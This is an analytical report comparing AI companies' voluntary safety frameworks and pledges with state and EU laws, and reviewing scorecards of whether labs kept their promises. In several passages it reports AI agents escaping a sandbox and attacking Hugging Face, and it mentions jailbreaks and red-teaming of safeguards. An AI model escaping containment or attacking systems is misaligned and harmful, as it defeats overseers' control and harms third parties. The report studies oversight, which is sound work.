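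Political attention is a more likely explanation for the timing than any single bill. Anthropic published the policy 60 days after it joined the White House commitments and about six weeks before the British government's AI Safety Summit. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a document it prepared for the British government, Anthropic welcomed the government's support for such policies and said it had published its own because it wanted all frontier developers to adopt them. That stated reason is consistent both with concern about risk and with a wish to write the template before legislators wrote a different one.

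The expected floor in September 2023 was low. Suppose an informed observer then saw a 20% chance that an American law would require published frameworks from January 2025. Such a law would have covered the last 12 of the 27 months before SB 53 took effect, so the expected floor was 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 months of having a published framework. Anthropic had one for all 27 months, almost 25 more than the floor. At a 50% chance, the floor would have been 6 months, and Anthropic would have exceeded it by 21.

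These figures cover only the duty to publish a framework and follow it. Anthropic also promised to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. SB 53 doesn't require such a promise, so that part of the policy has no binding date to measure against, and its lead time grows for as long as the company maintains the commitment.

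### OpenAI's proposal of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they presented the limits as a way to preserve human control while continuing to build smarter systems. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. A lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

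OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Jakub Pachocki had proposed the same idea a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported at the time in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

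The political calendar looks very different from that of 2023. Franzen (2026) reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that Democrats had won both houses of Congress on 3 November, 27 days before the proposal. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) judged strong AI legislation "much more likely" in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* and predicted that AI companies would tone down their opposition.

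Members of Congress released the SAFE AI Act in the same week as OpenAI's proposal. Hashim and colleagues call the act the first bill to address the pace of AI development directly, because it would allow limits on capability growth. The proposal and the bill are similar enough that a lab could present one as a substitute for the other.

A blog post takes days to write, so the elections could easily have prompted this one, but they can't have prompted the underlying idea. In OpenAI's May 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had already suggested that labs might agree to cap the yearly growth of frontier capabilities. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) adds two more recent precedents. In September 2026 Altman asked the UN Security Council for shared standards, and OpenAI paused training and testing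 of its most capable models after an agent escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

Even the September events don't predate the legal threat. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. By 15 September, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Senator John Kennedy was preparing a "kill switch" bill, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Only the 2023 post is clearly earlier, and it came with no commitment by OpenAI to slow down by itself.

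The larger problem is that OpenAI hasn't begun to observe a limit. As Constantin notes, the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Suppose the president signed the SAFE AI Act at the end of March 2027 and its limits took effect 18 months later, at the end of September 2028. A lab that had observed a published limit since November 2026 would have a lead time of 22 months. OpenAI's lead time will start when it names a limit and applies it to a model.

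If OpenAI does that soon, the elections need not reduce its credit much. Suppose they raised the chance of binding capability limits by the end of 2028 from 2% to 10%. A lab that adopted equivalent limits after the elections would still exceed the expected floor by 0.9, compared with 0.98 before them. For now, the proposal's vagueness is a much better reason to withhold credit than its date.

### Incidents that move companies and legislators together

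A company may announce a commitment just after a bill appears because the same accident prompted both. For example, on 16 September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The letter cited a wave of incidents involving AI agents as grounds for binding standards and acknowledged that leading labs had recently made voluntary commitments to transparency. The day before, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. A timeline of that month would show commitments and bills close together even if the labs had acted without considering Congress.

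An observer can separate the two causes by checking whether the company's response fits the accident or the bill. OpenAI's September pause fits the accident, since a lab that has just lost control of an agent has an obvious reason to stop training and testing until it has repaired the containment. If a lab responded to an escaped agent by publishing a framework with the same headings as a pending bill, the bill would be the better explanation. An observer can also check the lab's history, because a lab that tightened security after earlier incidents, when no legislature was paying attention, has probably done so again for the same reason.

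### Companies that follow one another

Anthropic was the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy, according to *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?*. OpenAI followed with a comparable document three months later and Google DeepMind after eight. Both documents came long before SB 53, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have been keeping up with a competitor, since customers, staff and journalists would otherwise have asked why they had no such policy.

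Imitation still counts as voluntary action because no law forced it, but it changes who deserves the credit. Anthropic had said it wanted other developers to adopt such policies, so if its example persuaded them, part of their lead time is due to its decision. Imitation also means that observers shouldn't treat the companies as independent cases. The sixteen signatures in Seoul are closer to one event than to sixteen, and four of the seven White House signatories belonged to a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, within days of their pledge.

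The best check is to compare companies that face the same competition but not the same legal requirements. A developer with annual revenue of $300 million is exempt from SB 53's requirement to publish a framework. If it publishes one soon after a larger rival does, imitation is the more likely cause. If only companies with revenue above $500 million publish, and they do so as the deadline approaches, the law is the more likely cause.

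### Laws that copy what companies already do

Legislators often look at what companies are doing and write it into law. That would help explain why, in the CSIS survey, the state bills that passed were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice. Anthropic likewise described SB 53 as formalizing practices that responsible labs "already voluntarily follow". A long lead time may therefore show that a company influenced the law, rather than that it moved ahead of a law that developed independently.

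An industry can look better than it is when legislators are more likely to enact duties that companies already practise. Suppose legislators consider ten duties, and companies already practise four of them. The legislature enacts three of those four and only one of the other six. Someone who later reads the statute will find that companies were already practising 75% of its duties before it passed, although they were practising only 40% of the duties legislators considered.

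The remedy is to compare announcements with proposed duties that never became law as well as with enacted ones. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying models that posed too high a risk, but the final text omits this. The companies in Seoul had already pledged to hold such models back. Because that pledge goes further than the state laws, comparing it with the enacted text alone would not give it a lead time. By contrast, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. A lab that lacked this ability in 2024 was not ahead of the legislature on that point, even though the duty never became law.

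An observer can also look at who helped shape the rules. CSIS attributes the similarity of the American and European rules to years of parallel work by many of the same people, including experts, campaigners and the companies themselves. In 2025, at about the time legislators were debating the main state bills, Anthropic published a model framework for them to use. Its influence had limits, because the proposal lacked measures to secure models against theft and attack, while every other set of rules that CSIS compared includes them and SB 53 also covers security.

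Influencing a law can be a form of leadership, since the law may extend a lab's practice to reluctant competitors. But the example can also limit what lawmakers require. CSIS describes a possible "lock-in effect", in which the bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards SB 53 once its milder final version existed. We can't tell from the dates whether those states would otherwise have passed something stronger.

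### What lead time can rule out

Timing supports one firm conclusion, that a company was not complying early with a text requiring a practice if it began the practice before any legislator or government had published that text. The gap should be longer than the time the company could have had private notice of a draft, which may be several months for a bill under negotiation. Anthropic's 2023 policy easily passes this test for SB 53. It fails the test for SB 294, and the only grounds for thinking it was not early compliance with that bill are the bill's weakness and the time needed to write the policy.

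A long lead time can't rule out that a lab wants to prevent or shape the law, because, as in the preemption model, a company with that aim also has reason to move early. An observer should therefore expect early adoption both from a lab that cares about risk and from one that wants to keep control of the rules.

A short lead time is weaker evidence of anticipatory compliance than it looks, because a company may be putting an old practice into a new document. The observer has to trace the practice back to its first use before concluding that the law forced it. If there is no earlier trace, and the company acted only after the law became likely to pass, the observer should assume anticipatory compliance unless the company produces evidence to the contrary, such as dated internal plans or contracts with outside testers that predate the bill.

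## Comparing the text of commitments with the text of laws

An observer has to compare a company's promise with the later law clause by clause to see how much of the law the promise covered, because the dates can show only that the company acted before the legislature did.

The observer breaks the commitment into separate promises, finds the closest legal duty for each, and rates the promise as below, equal to or above that duty on strictness, scope and verifiability. Strictness is how much the company has to do. Scope is which models, risks and people the promise covers. Verifiability is how easily an outsider could tell that the company had broken the promise.

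A promise can exceed a law in some respects and fall short of it in others. Suppose a law requires labs to test their largest models once a year and publish the results. A lab promises to test all its models twice a year but doesn't mention publishing. The promise is stricter than the law and broader in scope, but harder to verify.

The observer should also work from the enacted text. A CSIS summary, for instance, groups Illinois with the states that normally allow 15 days to report an incident, but the Illinois act allows 72 hours. Anyone relying on the summary would credit a lab for promising to report within five days, even though the law requires faster reporting.

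### What nine frameworks have in common

CSIS compared six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and the framework Anthropic proposed to legislators in 2025. All nine texts contain the same four measures. Developers must write a safety framework, publish it (sometimes with redactions), assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce them.

The Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal were the lightest of the nine. CSIS suggests that the companies prefer rules they can adapt to their own products and structure, and doesn't conclude that they want to do little about safety. A company may also promise more than it asks the law to require. For example, Anthropic's proposal has no security measures, but the company's compliance framework explains how it protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

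CSIS also cites a 2025 report in which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, compared several companies' frameworks with the safety and security measures in the EU Code and found a great deal of alignment. This alignment is weak evidence of leadership, since many of the same experts and companies helped to shape both kinds of text. It is also weak evidence that the law forced the companies to act, because several of the frameworks are older than the Code.

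The nine texts differ more in scope. All the American bills cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed with little human control. The EU Code adds large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Two frameworks can therefore both promise a "risk assessment" but cover quite different dangers.

A mark of "equal" means only that a lab has promised what the law already requires, and that doesn't make its framework adequate. METR (2025) published a sample framework built mainly from the EU Code and SB 53, and warned that it did not believe the document "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

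### Two documents at one company

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep one document for regulators and another for their own policy. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, and was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document.

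OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. The document serves as the framework SB 53 requires and as a public summary of the one the EU Code requires, and it covers the models those laws cover. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called its older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds.

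Both companies' compliance documents include kinds of risk that their voluntary ones leave out. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, among other risks. The thresholds in its voluntary policy cover only chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

OpenAI's compliance document also covers manipulation, such as election interference. Critics say the company dropped this category from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, according to Marchetti's *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*. The EU Code is the most likely reason OpenAI brought it back. But the commitment is weak, because OpenAI defines three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation, for which it calls its approach "exploratory".

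Definitions can narrow a promise too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and leaves statutory definitions to the company's compliance documents. An accident that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe under SB 53 but might not under the voluntary policy.

Some promises appear only in the voluntary documents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches its "Critical" level, even if the company never plans to release it. The compliance document prohibits deploying a model whose risks are unacceptable, but has no such rule for development. The difference became important in September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level, for cyberattacks.

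Anthropic's voluntary policy promises outside reviews and, in some circumstances, delays to development. The company's summaries of its compliance framework mention neither. OpenAI's voluntary promises may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026.

### Whether the split lets a lab weaken its promises

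Critics can object that a lab with two documents will put promises that are easy to keep in the one the state enforces and harder ones in the one the lab can abandon. Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies can't abandon safety commitments "quietly", but the law penalises a company for breaking the framework that the statute requires, and Anthropic says its voluntary policy is a separate document.

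The objection is weaker when a company revises a promise openly. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. It replaced that promise with narrower ones in February 2026. It could have done the same with a promise in a compliance framework, because SB 53 lets companies revise their frameworks whenever they like.

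Anthropic's rule for changing its voluntary policy is stricter than SB 53 on timing. The company promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, while SB 53 allows 30 days. However, Anthropic promises only to list its changes, while SB 53 also requires a justification.

The split does weaken enforcement when a company breaks a promise that is still in the document. California could sue OpenAI for deploying a model it had judged unacceptably risky, because that would breach its compliance framework. But if OpenAI trained a Critical model without the safeguards in its Preparedness Framework, the state would first have to show that this document was legally part of the required framework, or that OpenAI had misled the public.

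The first argument is easier to make about OpenAI because its compliance document states that the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs deployment. Anthropic separates its documents more sharply, so the objection applies more strongly to Anthropic.

A single document might not produce better promises, though, because companies that had to defend every sentence in court would probably promise less. An observer can credit a voluntary promise for its content and still rate it lower for being harder to enforce.

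### The history of the audit clause

Outside audits are a useful test because legislators have added and removed the requirement several times. According to CSIS, SB 53 had no audit requirement at first. Legislators added one in July 2025 and then removed it from the final text. An early version of New York's RAISE Act also required audits, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. Illinois kept its yearly audit requirement, and a pending Michigan bill would also require audits.

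Europe has also argued over whether to require outside evaluation. The AI Act makes it optional, but the Code of Practice requires it unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who helped write the Code, insisted that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework", while companies complained that the requirement went beyond the Act.

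An outside evaluator under the EU Code tests what a model can do, while an auditor under the Illinois act checks whether the company followed its framework. A lab that pays experts to test a new model has therefore not done what Illinois will require, even if it calls the work an audit.

Anthropic promised outside reviews while no American law required them. Its October 2024 policy provided for external experts to comment on its risk assessments. The policy came a month after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have placed duties on auditors, and nine months before an audit clause was added to SB 53. Anthropic may have drafted the promise while SB 1047 was still pending, but it left the promise in the policy after the veto.

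The current terms are more demanding, but they apply only under certain conditions. Anthropic publishes regular "Risk Reports" on its models. It must get an outside review of a report that covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research) if the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. Reviewers receive a nearly complete copy, can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and can publish criticism if they protect confidential information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, approves the reviewers and can request a review at any time.

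The first condition is already hard to apply. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. As Zinner explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company had said a day earlier that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met it. The policy requires a review when a particular model crosses the threshold. Anthropic could therefore argue that the company has met the threshold but no current model has, so the policy doesn't yet require a review.

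METR's work for Anthropic shows how much the terms of access affect what the public learns. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic could remove non-public information from what METR published, and METR could disclose any removals. In the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers can learn that METR disagrees with Anthropic but can't check most of METR's reasons.

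In September 2026 Anthropic went further and gave outside evaluators permanent access to the company, according to Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the commitment as voluntary and unilateral. No state law requires such access. But the promise isn't in the Responsible Scaling Policy, whose July version was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, so the policy's rules on publishing changes don't apply to it.

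OpenAI's compliance document commits it to much less. It says the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which is enough for SB 53 but would fall short of the EU Code. OpenAI's fuller European framework may contain a firmer promise.

### Seven clauses from Anthropic's policy

The table compares seven promises in version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, with the nearest duties in American state law.

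| Promise | Nearest legal duty | Strictness | Scope | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, including why the benefits justify the risks | SB 53: publish a summary of risk assessments with each new frontier model | Above | Mixed: no compute threshold, but fewer kinds of risk | Above |
| Keep to the safeguards in a Risk Report, or report noteworthy changes | SB 53: follow the published framework | Below | Above: includes smaller models | Below: Anthropic reports on itself |
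| Get an outside review of a heavily redacted report on a highly capable model | None until the Illinois audit in 2028 | Above for now | Narrow: both conditions must hold | Mixed: public findings, but company insiders judge the conditions |
| Hire a third party about once a year to check the policy's main procedures | Illinois: yearly audit from 2028 | Above until 2028, then about equal | Different: checks the voluntary policy | Weak: no promise to publish the findings |
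| Let staff report breaches anonymously and protect them from retaliation | SB 53: anonymous channel and no retaliation | Equal | Above: covers breaches of the voluntary policy | Equal: outsiders see little of either |
| Publish policy changes on or before the day they take effect | SB 53: publish changes and reasons within 30 days | Mixed: sooner, but without reasons | Equal: each covers its own document | Equal |
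| Delay a highly capable model if Anthropic is clearly ahead and can't make a strong case for its safety | None | Above | Narrow: only with a clear lead | Weak: Anthropic judges its own lead |

The Risk Reports are the clearest gain. They cover every model Anthropic has released to the public, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which the state laws largely do not cover. European law already requires Anthropic to assess any of these smaller models that it trained with more than 10^25 operations and offers in Europe. For those models, the company therefore deserves extra credit mainly for publishing its reasoning.

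Anthropic's promise to keep to the safeguards in a Risk Report is weaker than the law because the company can depart from them and disclose the change afterwards. If it changed a safeguard the day after publishing a report, readers might not find out for six months. Anthropic must still follow its compliance framework for models above the threshold, so the weaker promise matters mainly for those below it.

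No state requires an audit in 2026, so the yearly third-party check gets full credit. It will lose much of that credit when the Illinois audits begin, because one check a year would then exceed the expected floor by at most 0.4 audits, and only if it were as thorough as an Illinois audit.

Adding up the marks would be misleading. Splitting the first promise into promises to assess each threat, estimate the overall risk and explain the benefits would turn one "above" into three without making Anthropic do anything more. The rows also differ in importance. A promise to delay a dangerous model could prevent far more harm than early notice of a policy change.

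A comparison that starts from a company's promises also misses legal duties the company made no promise about. The Responsible Scaling Policy contains no promise to report safety incidents to a government, although SB 53 requires reports within 15 days. Anthropic covers incidents in its compliance framework, so it isn't ignoring the duty. But an observer should check the statute for duties the policy omits before deciding that the policy exceeds the law.

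### Promises to hold a model back

No American state law requires a developer to pause training, so any binding promise to pause is stricter than the legal minimum. Its value depends on how often it would apply. Anthropic promises a delay in two situations, both involving a highly capable model. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make that argument, but its own protections are weaker than theirs.

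Suppose, using invented probabilities, that there is a 30% chance that Anthropic builds a highly capable model well before anyone else, and a 50% chance that it would then have clear evidence of its lead. The first promise would apply in 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of cases, while an unconditional promise to delay until the risk was contained would apply in all of them. The first promise also lapses once Anthropic believes it has lost its lead.

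Anthropic justifies the conditions by arguing that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. That may be correct, and a lab can sincerely make its restraint depend on its rivals. The policy also leaves Anthropic free to pause in other circumstances, but this adds nothing to what it has promised, because every lab already has that freedom.

OpenAI's promise not to deploy a model with unacceptable risks is unusual because it is in the framework OpenAI wrote to comply with California law. New York's legislators dropped a similar ban from the RAISE Act, but California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the promise as long as it stays in the framework. OpenAI also wrote the framework for the EU Code, so European rules may be part of the reason for the promise. The promise is hard to enforce, though, because OpenAI decides which risks are acceptable.

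### Wording that nobody can breach

Some sentences sound strict but rule nothing out. To test one, an observer can try to describe an event that would clearly break it.

| Wording | What would break it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic will publish a Risk Report "every 3-6 months" | Seven months without a report |
| OpenAI doesn't deploy a High-capability model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks | Deployment after OpenAI itself had judged the safeguards insufficient |
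| Anthropic will "broadly expect to lead the industry" in reducing risks from highly automated AI research | Almost nothing |
| OpenAI "may solicit" outside advice | Nothing |

OpenAI's leaders decide what is sufficient under the promise about High-capability models, even though the promise looks absolute. They can reject their internal safety group's recommendations, so deploying a model against the group's advice would not necessarily break the promise. To judge whether it did, an outsider would need to know what the leaders believed about the risks.

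A statement about what the industry ought to do may not commit the company that makes it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases, which are comprehensive arguments backed by evidence, "an aspirational north star". OpenAI could continue a run with only a partial safety case without breaking any commitment in that sentence. If it promised to publish a safety case before each run, outsiders could check whether it had done so.

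Even a non-binding goal can be easier to check than a firm promise. Anthropic says the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap are "not hard commitments". One was to develop, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for getting past its chemical and biological weapons safeguards. The method had to work at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing its automated system with bounties it ran between April and September. Anthropic assessed its own results, but the deadline and the standard of comparison would have made a failure hard to hide.

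Regulators may reduce the room for vague wording. Ziosi and colleagues note that California has yet to decide how detailed frameworks should be. From January 2027, New York will require large developers to describe their practices "in detail". If regulators decide that "may solicit" is too vague to meet that standard, a lab that then names its evaluators and says when they will test its models will be complying with the law.

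## Whether companies did what they promised

Clear wording lets outsiders check a promise, but someone still has to go back later and check it. How well a company has kept its past promises affects how much credit its next one deserves. A pledge that goes beyond the expected minimum adds nothing if the company drops it, and observers have little besides the company's past conduct to help them predict whether it will.

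Most evidence on whether companies kept their promises comes from scorecards, which researchers compile mainly from what companies publish. In November 2026 the public learned more about what had happened inside OpenAI and Anthropic, and some of this didn't match the companies' scores.

### The White House commitments

The seven companies that made commitments to the White House in July 2023 agreed to eight of them. They would:

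- attack their own models to find dangerous flaws, which is known as red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect their model weights
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- label audio and images made by AI
- publish their models' abilities and limits
- research risks to society
- help with problems such as climate change and cancer

They said they intended to keep these commitments until regulation covered the same issues. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

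In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point for an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 gave enough evidence that it had done what the indicator describes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed and settled the 117 on which they disagreed.

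One indicator comes from the promise to limit access to model weights "to those whose job function requires it". The researchers looked for a document in which each company said it did this. Anthropic's safety policy described tools for managing access but didn't specifically mention restricting access to the weights, so Anthropic scored zero. Anthropic probably doesn't let every employee copy its most valuable asset. The zero means only that the researchers found no clear public statement.

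OpenAI scored highest with 25 out of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 24 and Google with 23. Apple scored lowest with 4. The average score was 52% according to the published abstract and 53% according to the full paper.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, which a thief could use to run a model without its safeguards. The abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment, with eleven companies at zero, but the paper's detailed scores average 23%, with ten at zero. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company, which gets full marks in the detailed scores but counts as a zero in the abstract. With only three indicators for the commitment, one company's marks can move the average by six points.

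The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than fifteen months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group did better because the commitments fitted its business better, rather than because it had two extra months. Inflection signed in July but scored only 37%, below the September average, which supports this explanation. The other six July signatories averaged 74%, and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. An observer therefore shouldn't treat an early signature as a good sign in itself.

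The scores don't prove that a company kept or broke its word. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, so a company with a low score could have kept the other seven without disclosing it. A high score can also overstate what a company did. Anthropic got four points for labelling audio and images because it makes no models that produce them. Without those four indicators, its score falls from 80% to 77%. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

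Some companies met the wording of a promise without fulfilling much of its purpose. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* found that Google, Microsoft and Meta all paid outsiders for reporting flaws but excluded jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The commitment was worded loosely enough to allow this. OpenAI's programme excluded all problems with its models, according to Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the labs. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks on this commitment, so either the company had improved its programme by the end of 2024 or the two assessments used different standards.

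We also can't tell from the scores whether the commitments changed anything. All sixteen companies kept their promise to report what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since a company has to describe a model to sell it. Most of the companies would probably have reported this without the promise.

### The Seoul commitments and the safety indexes

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, promising to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that month that most of them, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. Four more companies have signed since. METR counted only twelve companies with a published framework in 2025, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had none.

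SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has rated how much AI companies' safety frameworks commit them to do. A framework that doesn't mention a practice scores 0% for it, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

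Stelling and colleagues assessed only what companies had written, so their scores don't measure whether companies followed through. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54%. The scores show how little most companies had promised. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and without that definition nobody can tell whether a company has accepted too much.

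For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades.

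| Scorecard | What it measures | Companies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Published evidence of keeping the White House commitments, to the end of 2024 | 16 | OpenAI 83%, Apple 13% |
| The Midas Project | Whether companies met the Seoul commitments, February 2025 | 16 | Most fell short |
| Stelling and colleagues | The content of published frameworks, 2025 | 12 | Anthropic 34%, Cohere 8% |
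| Future of Life Institute | Promises, practices and harms, to June 2026 | 9 | Anthropic C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind C, Mistral F |

### Why the scorecards disagree

OpenAI ranks first on one scorecard and Anthropic on two others, but these results conflict only slightly, because the two companies were one point out of 30 apart on the White House commitments.

SaferAI gave Anthropic's framework 34%, and the institute's experts, who used SaferAI's list of indicators and some of its evidence, gave it a B-minus. SaferAI's figure is a share of what mature industries do, while the experts gave letter grades using their own judgement. The frameworks also changed between the two assessments. Both assessments found that Anthropic has the best framework, but because they share evidence, their agreement should count for less than agreement between two independent assessments.

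The scorecards disagree most about Meta, which scored 67% on the White House commitments and a D-plus in the institute's index. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even if a company's other conduct conflicted with them. The institute's experts also considered harm, and one called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a jury finding of $375 million against it. The first score is more useful for judging whether Meta took the steps it promised, but the harms are better evidence of whether children were safer.

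The institute's index also reflects its views on policy. Companies gain credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be controlled, and for filling in the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalises developers that let anyone download their models. An open release makes some safeguards impossible to maintain, so the low grade may be a fair judgement of risk. But it is evidence that Mistral broke a promise only if Mistral had promised those safeguards.

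Small changes in a grade mean very little. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave OpenAI 2.31, a C-plus, and the 2026 edition gave it 2.28, a C. Different experts, or the same experts on a different day, could easily have produced a gap of 0.03.

### What published evidence leaves out

All these scorecards depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely publish enough about it.

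Suppose that 60 out of 100 labs restrict access to their weights, that half of those 60 publish the fact, and that no lab lies. Thirty labs would get the point and the other 70 would get a zero, but 30 of those 70 (43%) would have kept their promise. If publishing security details helps attackers, the most careful labs may be among those that publish the least.

A lab can also look worse because it answered a question that its competitors avoided. The institute's survey asked companies how their outside testing related to their own staff's use of the model. Only OpenAI explained this, saying that outsiders had finished testing only after "some period of broad internal use". The institute reasonably criticised the delay, but the other companies may have delayed just as long and escaped criticism because they did not answer.

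Disclosure has also become less voluntary. Wang and colleagues collected their evidence before any American state required safety frameworks. By 2026 SB 53 was in force, and the institute noted that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The institute gave its experts a summary of the relevant laws but didn't tell them to discount what the law required. It distinguished legal compliance from voluntary action only for three Chinese developers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, saying their ratings mostly reflected Chinese regulation "rather than independent safety leadership". American companies' ratings need the same correction, since a better transparency grade in 2026 may mean only that a company obeyed the law.

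Published evidence can also fail to show how well a company did the work. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming, but Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, into one week. A whistleblower told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. Both accounts can be true, because the rubric covers whether a company tests its models, not whether it leaves enough time to act on the results.

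### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In the institute's 2026 index, OpenAI led in risk assessment because of its broad range of tests and its work with outside evaluators. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its safety practices on 16 November 2026. No court has yet tested the allegations in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state makes them "based on information and belief", which means that it thinks they are true but doesn't claim to know them first-hand.

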